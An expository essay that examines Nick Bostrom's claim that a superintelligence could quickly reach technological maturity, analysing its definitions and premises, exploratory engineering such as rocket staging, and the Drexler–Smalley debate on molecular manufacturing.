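# Technological maturity and how fast a superintelligence could reach it

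## The claim and the steps of the argument

Technological maturity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the point at which a civilization's capabilities give it a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including science and invention. Bostrom holds that a civilization with a superintelligence could reach technological maturity in a short time. Cures for ageing, settlements in space and the copying of minds into computers might take human researchers thousands of years, but a superintelligence could develop them close together, which Bostrom calls a telescoping of the future. Anyone who accepts this claim has to expect these technologies very soon after superintelligence arrives.

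### What would make the claim true or false

Let H be the time that human researchers would need to reach technological maturity on their own, and let S be the time from the first superintelligence to maturity. The telescoping claim is that S is a small fraction of H. If H is 5,000 years and S is 25 years, the time is shortened by a factor of 200. If S is 2,500 years, the time is halved, which is a large reduction but not telescoping.

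H can only be estimated in a world that builds a superintelligence, because no one there will observe it. S can in principle be observed, so the claim of "soon" can be tested. If a superintelligence had worked on medicine for two centuries with ample resources, and people still aged although physics plainly permits a cure, "soon" would have been wrong, at least for that capability.

The word "could" also limits Bostrom's claim to what a superintelligence would be able to do. The claim would not be refuted if a superintelligence's owners forbade it to do research, or if it pursued some other goal. It also doesn't imply that anybody benefits, since a civilization may obtain a capability and use it badly or never use it.

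### Technology and superintelligence

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) uses "technology" to mean all the instrumentally useful information that a culture can transmit. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, which is mostly machines. It covers tractors and machine guns, but also language, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual for running meetings.

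If technology is information, then inventing means finding information, which is intellectual work, and others can easily copy what has been found. But a civilization that has only the blueprint of a power station gets no electricity from it. Maturity is a level of productivity and control, so it requires building things as well as knowing how to build them. An argument that more intelligence leads to maturity must also account for the building.

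Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has changed little in almost thirty years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) already required an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition left open whether it would run on a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many others. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He also distinguished a weak superintelligence, which has roughly human abilities at a much higher speed, and in a 2005 postscript contrasted it with a strong one, which is also functionally superior.

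Bostrom (2014) replaced that pair with three forms in *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects, organized so that the whole vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Present-day science does not qualify, because it is itself an existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is one of quality, because a chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not work out orbital mechanics. Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could in time build the others.

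Each form would speed up invention by a different route. Bostrom (2009) shows how in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the question "What will change everything?" on the website Edge, which predates the book of the same title. He lists the advantages that machines would have over brains, starting with speed. He supposes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. An intellect sped up by that full factor would get through a thousand years of thought in just under nine hours. The switching speed of a component is only a loose guide to the thinking speed of a whole system, so the figure is a rough indication of what hardware might allow.

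Another advantage is copying, which would let a collective superintelligence grow quickly. Raising and training a human physicist takes more than two decades, but each copy of an artificial intellect could start work with everything its predecessors knew. Improvements in quality would come from better architectures and learning algorithms. Bostrom finds these improvements harder to predict than gains in processing power and memory, and thinks they may matter more.

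### From the last invention to the telescoped future

The oldest part of the argument comes from a 1965 article by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an intelligence explosion and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

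Good's phrase "last invention" is about who does the inventing. If machines invent better than people do, people can stop inventing, even if each new invention still takes the machines fifty years. Compression, the idea that inventions would also arrive much sooner, is a further claim. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made it in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. He wrote that developments people had thought might take a million years, if they ever came, would probably arrive within the next century.

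Bostrom's 1998 paper is about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he expected to be short for several reasons. AIs would help to build better AIs. Even without better software, the same AI would think twice as fast every eighteen months if hardware speed doubled at that rate. And one AI might load another's skills directly instead of repeating the training. Bostrom made no claim in the paper about what a superintelligence would then do to the rest of technology, or how quickly.

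In his 2009 Edge answer, Bostrom observes that every invention and theory so far has passed through the human intellect, and he suggests that human brain power is "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilization develops. He adds that brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a fixed constant. If it can grow a great deal, invention can speed up a great deal, and he concludes that a superintelligence could quickly develop all sorts of theoretically possible technologies. His examples include molecular manufacturing (building objects by controlling where individual molecules are placed), medical nanotechnology, mind uploading and self-replicating probes that colonize space.

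The telescoping phrase comes from Bostrom's 2015 TED talk. In Amara's English transcript, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the passage takes less than a minute. Bostrom repeats Good's line about the last invention and says that machines will be inventing "on digital timescales", which means "basically a telescoping of the future". He asks the audience to think of the technologies that humans might have developed "in the fullness of time" and that are consistent with the laws of physics. He says a superintelligence could develop all of them, "and possibly quite rapidly", and then describes such a superintelligence as having technological maturity.

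Bostrom has kept to this view. In a 2025 podcast interview, Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom*, he again spoke of the last invention, after which machine minds would do the inventing better and much faster. He compared the scale of the change to the origin of *Homo sapiens*, or even of life, rather than to the Industrial Revolution. He is most explicit in an undated quotation published in Shah's *Nick Bostrom*, which says that the physically possible technologies could follow "in short order" and that developments that once seemed millennia away could come soon after the transition to machine intelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper about when people now alive should want superintelligence launched, describes cures for all diseases and the rejuvenation of the old as "realistic and imminent" once a superintelligence guides science.

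### How soon Bostrom means by "soon"

Bostrom has put numbers on two other periods of time, and readers can easily apply them to the wrong one. In the TED talk, he cited a survey of AI experts whose median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a summary of the talk, gave this as a date for superintelligence instead. In the Edge answer, Bostrom used a much shorter span, "weeks, hours", to describe how long a self-improving machine might take to become radically superintelligent, and only in one type of scenario.

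None of these statements includes a number for the time from superintelligence to maturity. Bostrom says "quickly" in 2009, "possibly quite rapidly" in 2015 and "in short order" in the quotation that Shah published. The nearest thing to a figure is an assumption in the 2026 working paper. In its simplest model, the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old upon a successful launch, with no allowance for the time the new medicine might take to develop. This is a reasonable simplification for a model, but it covers only medicine, and maturity includes far more.

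Bostrom claims that a superintelligence could reach technological maturity in a short time rather than millennia, but he doesn't say how short. Ten years would fit his words. It is less clear whether a hundred would, though that is still much shorter than several millennia.

### The five premises

Bostrom gives the argument in pieces, across texts written for different audiences. A reader can assemble the pieces as follows.

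1. The capabilities that a civilization can obtain have a ceiling, which physical law and available resources set.
2. Research that continues for long enough brings a civilization close to that ceiling.
3. Inventive thinking is the main limit on the pace of research.
4. A superintelligence supplies vastly more inventive thinking than humanity does.
5. A superintelligence can also shorten the physical steps, such as experiments and construction.

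Therefore a civilization that has a superintelligence, and goes on doing research, reaches technological maturity soon afterwards.

The ceiling (premise 1) is implicit in Bostrom's choice of examples. He credits a superintelligence only with what is consistent with physics, and speaking of a feasible maximum presupposes that one exists. The approach to the ceiling (premise 2) is close to his technological completion conjecture, which says that if research does not effectively cease, a civilization will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

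Premise 3, about inventive thinking, is Bostrom's remark about brain power in his Edge answer. He says there that every invention has passed through a human mind, which shows that minds are necessary for invention. The argument depends on a stronger claim he also makes, qualified with "arguably", that minds are the chief limit on the pace of invention.

Premise 4 is partly true by definition. As Bostrom points out, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains is better than people at inventing. But the definition doesn't establish that it would do "vastly more" inventive thinking. That amount depends on how fast the system runs, how many copies the available computers can support and how much better each copy thinks.

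Bostrom says least about premise 5, which covers the physical steps, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Suppose that unaided research would take 5,000 years to reach maturity, with 4,500 spent thinking and 500 spent waiting for experiments to finish and factories to be built. An infinitely fast thinker would still have to wait 500 years. To reach maturity "soon", the superintelligence must also find ways to need fewer experiments, run them side by side, or build faster. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom recognizes this difficulty for weaker systems. He doubts that AI just short of human generality would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then take time to reach the world's population.

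### Destination and pace

The first two premises imply that there is an end state and that sustained research leads towards it, whoever does the research and however long it takes. The other three are about how fast research could get there. Either group can be true while the other is false, and the future would be very different depending on which group is false.

The destination premises could hold while the pace premises fail. Research would then approach a ceiling, but the speed of experiments and construction would determine when, and a superintelligence would bring the date forward only modestly. In that case, maturity would be a sound guide to the very distant future but not to the century after superintelligence. The completion conjecture is compatible with this. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom allows that a re-run of history might have had its Industrial Revolution at a quite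 different time, or had only a slow trickle of invention and no such revolution, but he still expects the important capabilities to come in the long run. He compares this to forecasting a traveller's progress, where we may have no idea where she will be after one hour but can be confident that she will have arrived after five.

In the reverse case, a superintelligence speeds up research a thousandfold, but the civilization never reaches technological maturity. There may be no ceiling, because each invention leads to others without end. Or there may be a ceiling that research never gets near, because some capabilities are too hard to reach or nobody ever pursues the one technology that would provide them. Inventions that had seemed millennia away would still arrive within a few years, so the future would telescope in the sense that most listeners to the TED talk probably understood. But a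 forecaster who assumed that the civilization had nearly everything physics allows would be wrong at every date.

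## Defining technological maturity

Bostrom has described technological maturity in several ways since 2003, and a civilization could fit one description but not another. How soon a superintelligence could reach maturity depends partly on which description he means.

### Bostrom's formulations from 2003 to 2024

An early version of the definition appears in Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on the simulation argument, which concerns the chance that we live inside a computer simulation. The paper describes a "posthuman" stage, at which humanity has gained most of the capabilities that people can "currently show" to be compatible with physics and with limits on materials and energy. Someone could list these capabilities today, and the list would grow as science advanced. A physicist in 1900 could not have included nuclear reactors, because nobody discovered fission until 1938.

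In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom gave "posthuman" another meaning. A posthuman condition has at least one of several features, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or near-complete control over what most people see, hear and feel most of the time. These features describe how people live, while maturity concerns what a civilization can do. A society whose members live to 600 might still have slow computers and primitive spacecraft, and a technologically mature society might choose not to lengthen anyone's life.

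Bostrom (2013) gives the fullest definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He defines the feasible maximum of productivity and control as what humanity could achieve "in the fullness of time and in the absence of catastrophic defeaters". A defeater is an event that would cut development short, such as a war from which civilization never recovers. Without the qualifiers about time and defeaters, a society whose progress had stopped early might count as mature because it would never advance further. Bostrom classes such a society as permanently stagnant, and gives the example of a stable global regime that blocks technological change.

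His 2013 examples of mature capabilities are settling space on a large scale with self-replicating probes, enhancing human biology, building extremely powerful computers, emulating whole brains, and creating entirely artificial superintelligent minds. He adds that there may be many others, some of which people today cannot fully imagine.

When Bostrom explained the simulation argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he spoke of civilizations that go extinct before "technological maturity", whereas his 2003 paper referred to the posthuman stage. The change matters little for that argument, which requires only one capability, vast computing power. It matters more for a claim about all technologies, since "what we can now show to be possible" may be much less than "what is possible".

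*Deep Utopia*, his 2024 book about what would give life meaning once technology had solved most practical problems, has a shorter definition. A reader's review on Goodreads quotes it as a condition in which a set of capabilities affords control over nature "close to the maximum that could be achieved in the fullness of time". Unlike the 2013 definition, this one doesn't mention economic productivity separately. The omission usually makes no difference, because control over nature includes control over production. But a civilization that could rearrange matter at will and had a wasteful economic system would fit the 2024 definition better than the 2013 one.

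The capabilities Bostrom lists in the book include reversing ageing, enhancing cognition, producing any kind of sensory experience, and precisely controlling mood, motivation and personality. *New Book Summary*, a reader's digest, also highlights what Bostrom calls "autopotency", the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, mentions nanobots that would condition the body during sleep and AI-directed brain editing that would add skills without study. These examples mostly concern the body and mind because the book is about how people would live, and they do not replace the 2013 examples of probes and computers.

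Technological maturity is also a narrower idea than utopia. Bostrom defines it without reference to whether life is good, and his 2013 classification of existential risks includes a class in which humanity reaches maturity in a dismal and irreparable form. The Independent's article on the book conflates maturity with utopia, presenting it as the arrival of a world beyond scarcity and work.

The definition of technological maturity does not mention AI. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, interviewer Spencer Greenberg asks whether humanity could get to utopia without superintelligent AI. Bostrom answers that in principle humanity could have most or almost all of the same capabilities. Given unlimited time, he says, people might write a separate conventional program for every intellectual task in the economy. He considers AI the realistic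 route because one system that learns all the tasks is much easier to build.

This independence is necessary for comparing H, the time human researchers would need, with S, the time a superintelligence would need, because both have to end in the same state. The comparison is complicated by the 2013 examples, which include superintelligent minds. By the end of H, human researchers would have to know how to build a superintelligence without having used one.

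### Knowing how, being able to, and having done it

Suppose a superintelligence finishes a correct design for a self-replicating space probe five years after it is switched on. The civilization then has the knowledge to make the probe. It gains the working capacity in year 20, when the first factory able to make the probe opens, and has a deployed industry from year 60, when probes start leaving in large numbers.

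Bostrom's wording fits working capacity best. Knowledge alone is not enough, and a fleet is more than he requires, since the capabilities only have to make a high level of control possible. Requiring a standing factory for every capability would also be too strict. A civilization that can build one by known methods, with no further research, seems to have the capability in any sense that matters. Bostrom does not specify how long building it may take, but some limit is necessary, because a civilization that needed 300 years to build the factory would not have much control over anything in the meantime.

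The telescoping claim is easier to meet if technological maturity requires only designs than if it requires working technology. A superintelligence might plausibly work out a great many designs in a few years, and a defender could cite them as proof of the claim. Someone who took the claim to mean working clinics and departing spacecraft would have to wait much longer.

A civilization can also have a capability without using it. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering the order in which technologies arrive, Anders Sandberg discusses human reproductive cloning. Most countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the ban has worked simply because very few people want the technology. The absence of cloned people is therefore weak evidence about what biologists could do. Anyone measuring a civilization's maturity would have to look at demonstrations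 and prototypes as well as daily life.

### One planet or many

Bostrom separates two benefits of mature technology. A civilization could use basic resources such as matter, energy and time far more efficiently, and it could collect far more of them by settling space.

His estimates show how much these two benefits can differ. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people, it will hold 10^18 years of human life. His lower bound for the accessible universe, counting only biological humans, is 10^34 years, or 10^16 times as much. A civilization on one planet could use all the matter and energy there almost perfectly and still control a negligible share of what it might eventually control.

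A civilization could quickly become more efficient at using resources, but it could not quickly expand the total it commands. In a passage reproduced in the collection *quotes future of humanity*, Bostrom pictures settlement as a sphere centred on Earth that expands at a significant fraction of the speed of light. Even at almost the speed of light, reaching the far side of the Milky Way would take tens of thousands of years. If maturity meant commanding nearly all the resources a civilization could ever command, no amount of intelligence would bring it about soon, and the telescoping claim would be false however fast research advanced.

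The claim could be true only if maturity means using the resources within reach efficiently and being able to start settling space. The 2013 text supports this reading, because Bostrom writes that a mature civilization "could" settle space on a large scale. A civilization may therefore be mature before its first probe arrives anywhere.

### What "feasible" and "close to" leave open

A few capabilities may require more than a planet can supply. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, an essay on *Deep Utopia*, describes a hypothetical future in which the only remaining science requires a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI with a brain the size of Jupiter. Nobody has shown that such an accelerator would break a law of physics, but whether it is feasible is much less clear.

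"Feasible" can mean that physical law and the available materials permit a technology, or that research could actually develop it. These meanings differ because, as Bostrom allows, some possible technologies might be too difficult ever to develop. If "feasible" means what research could develop, the claim that endless research leads to the maximum is nearly true by definition, since the maximum is wherever endless research would end up. The claim is substantial, and might be false, only in the physical sense. Bostrom says that his completion conjecture is not a tautology, so he needs that sense.

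That sense places the ceiling very high, so the definition depends heavily on what counts as "close to" it. A civilization without a galaxy-sized accelerator could still be close to the maximum if the accelerator matters little for productivity and control. But there is no agreed way to measure closeness. Suppose physics permits computers a trillion times as efficient as today's, and a civilization gets within a factor of a thousand of that limit. Its computers have only 0.1 percent of the possible efficiency, but they are a billion times as efficient as ours, so the civilization has covered nine of the twelve factors of ten between today's computers and the limit.

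The appropriate measure depends on the question. The missing factor of a thousand means a civilization could run a thousand times fewer emulated minds, but it may not affect whether the civilization can emulate a mind at all.

There is also no rule for adding up different capabilities. Bostrom does not say whether a civilization with nearly perfect computers and excellent spacecraft but no cure for ageing is close to the maximum. Most people would probably say it lacked something important, but that is a judgment about what matters to people, which measuring productivity would not settle.

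### Whether a civilization could tell that it had arrived

For some capabilities, a civilization could compare its performance with a limit derived from physics, as engineers compare a heat engine's efficiency with the maximum that thermodynamics allows. If an engine reaches 95 percent of that maximum, a better engine could be only slightly more efficient.

This method doesn't help with capabilities that nobody has thought of. The 2003 checklist avoids the problem by including only what people can already show to be possible, so a civilization could complete it. But the civilization might then conclude too early that it is mature, as the physicist of 1900 would have done without knowing about nuclear power. The 2013 definition instead refers to the real maximum, which a civilization with incomplete physics may be unable to identify.

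A long period without new capabilities would be some evidence that a civilization had reached technological maturity, but stagnation could also explain it. Two centuries without a major invention might mean that few are left to make, that everybody shares the same mistaken theory, or that a government punishes experimentation. If many independent groups with ample resources had kept searching in different ways and found nothing, the evidence would be better and would justify confidence, though it still wouldn't be proof.

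### Why maturity cannot mean building everything

A tempting simplification is that a mature civilization has made everything that physics allows. Proteins show why no civilization could do this. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds. A chain 100 units long has 20 options at each position, so the number of possible chains is 20 multiplied by itself 100 times:

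20^100 = 10^(100 × log₁₀ 20) ≈ 10^(100 × 1.301) ≈ 10^130

A protein chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so there are about 10^50 sequences for every atom. Each of these proteins contains more than a thousand atoms, so fewer than 10^77 could exist at once even if they made up all the matter in the observable universe. If all of them were rebuilt into new sequences every second, without ever repeating one, trying every sequence would take more than 10^45 years, while the universe is about 10^10 years old. Many natural proteins are several times longer than 100 amino acids and have even more possible sequences.

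Sandberg argues that there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, but intelligent life has access to only finite matter and probably finite time, because the expansion of the universe limits what it can reach and protons are likely to decay.

He also rightly calls this "an uninteresting complaint" against the completion conjecture. He argues that what matters is whether an advanced civilization has all the significant technological capabilities, or could achieve a missing one if somebody, even just an individual or a small group, needed or wanted it. Bostrom's phrase "important basic capabilities" already suggests that he didn't mean individual devices. Sandberg's version adds that a capability can count even if nobody has used it yet.

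A print shop, for example, can print any 300-page book a customer brings in. There are far more possible 300-page books than atoms in the universe, so most of them will never be printed, but nobody regards printing as incomplete for that reason.

The comparison also shows a gap in the repair. A print shop's customer supplies the text, but a patient who needs a protein that destroys a tumour does not supply the sequence. Making any specified protein is a different ability from finding one that does a specified job, and a civilization with only the first ability could produce the cure but would not know which sequence to make. Since nobody can try 10^130 candidates, finding the sequence requires theory good enough to lead more or less directly to a useful one.

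"Could achieve it if wanted" has to exclude long research projects, because otherwise it would apply to nearly any civilization that would eventually succeed, including ours. Sandberg mentions a borderline historical case. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of his device by 1991. The workshops of Babbage's time could probably have met the necessary tolerances. On a generous reading, Victorian Britain could have built a mechanical computer but did not want one enough. A stricter reading is that it lacked the capability, because nobody had managed to organize and finish such a project.

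### A cure for ageing, a best battery and a best novel

The repaired definition works well for a cure for ageing because there is little doubt about what success would look like. The goal is a physical effect, that a person's risk of death stops rising with age, and it doesn't matter how a treatment achieves it. Observers could check for this effect within a year or two. In a rich country, roughly fifty of every thousand 80-year-olds die within a year, compared with one or fewer of every thousand 20-year-olds, so the difference would be obvious if a thousand treated 80-year-olds had the death rate of 20-year-olds. Some vagueness remains about cost and supply, since a treatment that a civilization could give to only ten people a year would hardly count.

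The best possible battery is harder to define, because batteries can be good in different ways. A phone needs a lot of energy in a small space, while an electricity grid needs cheap storage that lasts for decades and does not catch fire. A design that holds more energy may survive fewer charging cycles. For a single quantity, such as energy per kilogram in a given chemical reaction, physics sets a limit, so "close to the maximum" has a clear meaning. For batteries in general, it can only mean that no feasible design would be much better in one respect without being worse in another.

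Maturity also probably does not require batteries at all. A battery is a device, and the basic capability is storing energy and releasing it where people want it. A civilization with a better way to do that could be fully mature with batteries no better than ours.

The definition gives almost no guidance about the best possible novel. There are only finitely many texts of up to 100,000 words, so for one reader with fixed tastes, some text must be at least as good as all the others. But physics sets no limit on literary quality to compare a draft with, and readers disagree and change their minds. Astral Codex Ten reports that Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived a billion years would exhaust the possible art. He suggests that people who ran out could adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to distinguish ever finer differences. If standards can change like that, there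 is no fixed maximum to be close to.

A weaker version can still be tested, such as the ability to write, on request, a novel that a given reader prefers to every existing one. That falls well short of the ability to write the best possible novel.

Even this would not satisfy a reader who wants a book by a human author. In an interview with Johnathan Bi, Bostrom says people may also want their priests and politicians to be human, even if a machine could have all the same functional attributes. Competition creates other wants that technology cannot meet for everybody. In the Cognitive Revolution episode, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. A mature civilization could build each of them an enormous yacht, but at least one would still be disappointed. No civilization could satisfy both, so the disappointment is not evidence that technology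 could still improve.

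## Finding out what physics allows and how far off it is

Bostrom defines technological maturity by a feasible maximum that nobody has observed, so estimating what a mature civilization could do requires calculating what machines could achieve before anyone can build them. A design that works on paper sets a lower limit on that maximum, and some laws of physics set an upper limit. The true maximum is somewhere between the two, and in some fields the gap is enormous.

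### Designing machines that nobody can build yet

The engineer Eric Drexler, who did much to popularize nanotechnology, called this pen-and-paper work "exploratory engineering" or "theoretical applied science." LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that an exploratory design leads only to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, whereas an ordinary engineering design leads to a product.

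The engineer first specifies a system in enough detail to calculate its performance, then does the calculation with well-established physics. Nanotechnology Now describes the usual division of labour, in which scientists develop theories and engineers apply only the most reliable ones. Wherever a quantity is uncertain, she assumes a value worse than she expects, such as a weaker metal or a less energetic fuel. If the design still works, she can conclude that performance at least this good is possible. It may not be the best possible, because she was looking for a design that is easy to check.

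Drexler's example is spaceflight, as quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). Nobody in the early twentieth century could build large aerospace vehicles, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

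The calculation is short. It uses an equation that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed that the rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and a good chemical fuel gives an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s. A single-stage rocket would therefore end its burn with e^(−9.4/3), or 4.4 percent, of its launch mass. If its tanks and engines weigh 10 percent of the launch mass, it cannot reach orbit even with no payload.

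If the rocket has three stages that each supply a third of the speed, each burn leaves 35 percent of the mass the rocket had when the burn started. If the rocket then drops empty tanks and engines weighing 10 percent of that starting mass, 25 percent remains. After three stages, 1.6 percent of the launch mass is in orbit. If the designer has badly underestimated the structure and it weighs twice as much, the payload falls to 0.35 percent, which is still 3.5 tonnes from a 1,000-tonne rocket. Exploratory engineers want wide margins so that an error of this size doesn't change the conclusion.

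*Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay defending the method, contrasts such designs with long-range weather forecasting, for which scientists had no demonstrated theory. It claims that new discoveries would not invalidate the designs, because they rest on thoroughly tested theories. This is a little too strong. Designers can rely on what is known about gravity and aluminium, but even a designer who knows all the relevant laws can overlook a way the machine might fail.

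The method has had several successes. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine article that applies it to future AI systems, cites the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 argument that known physics would allow someone to write the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one. Since the 1980s researchers have been finding algorithms for quantum computers that they could not yet build. The article excludes the original version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, because the model is uncomputable and so could not describe any machine.

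These cases are weaker evidence than they look, since people chose them knowing how they had turned out. Failures are also hard to find because waiting can confirm a claim that something is possible but can never refute it, so their scarcity doesn't show that the method is reliable.

### No route, cost or date

*My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler's description of exploratory engineering as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". These implications do not include when a technology will be built. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation was as true in 1903 as in 1957, when the first satellite went up, but a reader could not have used it to predict the 54-year delay. That delay depended on engine development, two world wars and governments' willingness to pay for missiles.

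A feasible design also doesn't show how to make the tools needed to build it. Bostrom calls this the bootstrap problem and notes that theoretical applied science might study it too. Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, has a chapter on it that works backwards from the finished factory through simpler systems, each of which could help to build the next. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes possible starting points in biotechnology, chemistry and scanning probe microscopes, which can manipulate matter directly at very small scales. Such a plan makes a design more credible, but we still wouldn't know whether a given stage would take five years or fifty.

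An exploratory engineer can at best estimate the running costs of a finished system. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) suggests that molecular factories could make solar-electric sheeting for about one cent per square metre, assuming that raw materials at a dollar per kilogram would be the main cost. This estimate excludes the cost of the research needed to build the first such factory.

*Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), the Oxford Martin School's summary of a lecture by Drexler, acknowledges these restrictions, describing the method as answering a "limited yet illuminating range of questions". Exploratory engineering can help describe the end state in the telescoping claim, but it does not provide a complete list of mature capabilities or a value for S, the time from superintelligence to maturity.

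### Drexler and Smalley on molecular manufacturing

Bostrom says theoretical applied science is arguably the best way to judge whether an imagined technology is feasible, but it won't always produce an answer everyone accepts. The most famous dispute is about molecular manufacturing, which means building objects molecule by molecule.

Much depends on whether factories could build with atomic precision. Edge's *Drexler's Law* records Drexler's view that any technology approaching the limits of physical law must build this way. If a moving part is a million times smaller and travels at the same speed, it can repeat its motion a million times as often, so a factory made of such parts could process far more material for its weight. Drexler expects a 10-kilogram factory to make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. Those products could include more factories, so a civilization with this technology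 could build very quickly.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, thought this was a fantasy. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his 2001 verdict that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world", alongside his remark from 2000 that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. Baum (2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between Smalley and Drexler in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

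Smalley originally objected that a machine would need many tiny manipulators, or "fingers", to control a reaction atom by atom, and that these would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together, and chemical bonds between neighbouring atoms would keep most of them in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells, also work without fingers.

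Smalley then asked whether Drexler's machines would contain enzymes. If so, he argued, they would need water, and chemistry in water cannot produce steel, a silicon crystal or most other materials that modern technology depends on. If not, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Smalley overstated the need for water, since Alexander Klibanov and other chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. But he was right to ask what chemistry Drexler had in mind.

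Drexler's answer was "machine-phase" chemistry, in which conveyors and positioning devices replace the liquid. Molecules in a liquid collide at random, and a machine that controls their positions prevents most of the many unwanted encounters. Drexler said the standard theory of reaction rates implied that, with suitably chosen molecules, such a machine could perform millions of steps per second as reliably as digital switches. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

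The argument about fingers was aimed at a design that Drexler did not defend. The short list is a much better objection, because molecular manufacturing needs extraordinary reliability. Suppose that a component takes a million placement steps and that each step fails with probability p. The chance that every step succeeds is

(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000p)

With one failure in a billion steps, 99.9 percent of the components are perfect, but with one in a million, only 37 percent are. With one in ten thousand, almost none are, even though a 99.99 percent success rate would be excellent for a laboratory reaction. Drexler's designs use redundancy to tolerate failed parts, and a factory could test small pieces and discard the bad ones. Even so, the error rate must be very low for enough different reactions to build something useful.

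The rocket engineers could measure the strength of aluminium, so doubling the weight of the structure gave them a generous margin. But nobody in 2003 had measured error rates for the reactions that Drexler proposed, so he had to calculate them. If a calculation could be wrong by several powers of ten, a safety factor of two or even a hundred may not be enough. The underlying dispute was about whether the theory of these reactions was good enough for engineers to rely on.

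Drexler, who was a party to the dispute, later wrote that the exchange showed Smalley had "nothing persuasive to say about the actual technical concepts". He was also pleased with a 2006 report by the US National Research Council, whose committee reviewed the analysis in *Nanosystems*. By his account, the report found that error rates, speed and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. That is fairer than calling the idea impossible, but it also means that Drexler had not established his lower bound, since that would require performance that can be predicted with confidence.

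Nobody has publicly demonstrated a factory of the kind Drexler described, and the disagreement persists. Bostrom noted in 2009 that considerable theoretical work had not produced a consensus. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, also found little consensus on whether such manufacturing is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive, if ever. Chemists have learned to design new proteins and fold DNA into precise structures of a million atoms, and Drexler counts both as progress on his route. But these structures form in water, as Smalley would have expected, so they don't settle who was right about the later stages of that route.

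### What living things show to be possible

Living things make some of these arguments unnecessary, because whatever exists must be possible. A bacterium is a machine that can copy itself in about 20 minutes under good conditions. The human brain shows that about 1.4 kilograms of matter running on some 20 watts can do science. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, an article on the website Soft Machines, points out that cells already make new molecules with great precision, process information and convert energy. It concludes that nanotechnology in a strong sense is possible in principle and that the open question is how to achieve it.

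The same article notes that cells work on quite different principles from Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering. A cell is soft and wet, and it relies on the random motion of molecules that a mechanical factory would try to suppress. So biology is strong evidence that molecular machines are possible, but much weaker evidence that a dry factory could make diamond parts.

J. Graham Ruby and colleagues reported in 2018 that the death rate of naked mole-rats in captivity does not rise with age, even long past the lifespan expected of a rodent that size. If they are right, no law of physics requires a mammal's risk of death to rise as it gets older. That doesn't show that a doctor could stop that rise in a person who is already 70.

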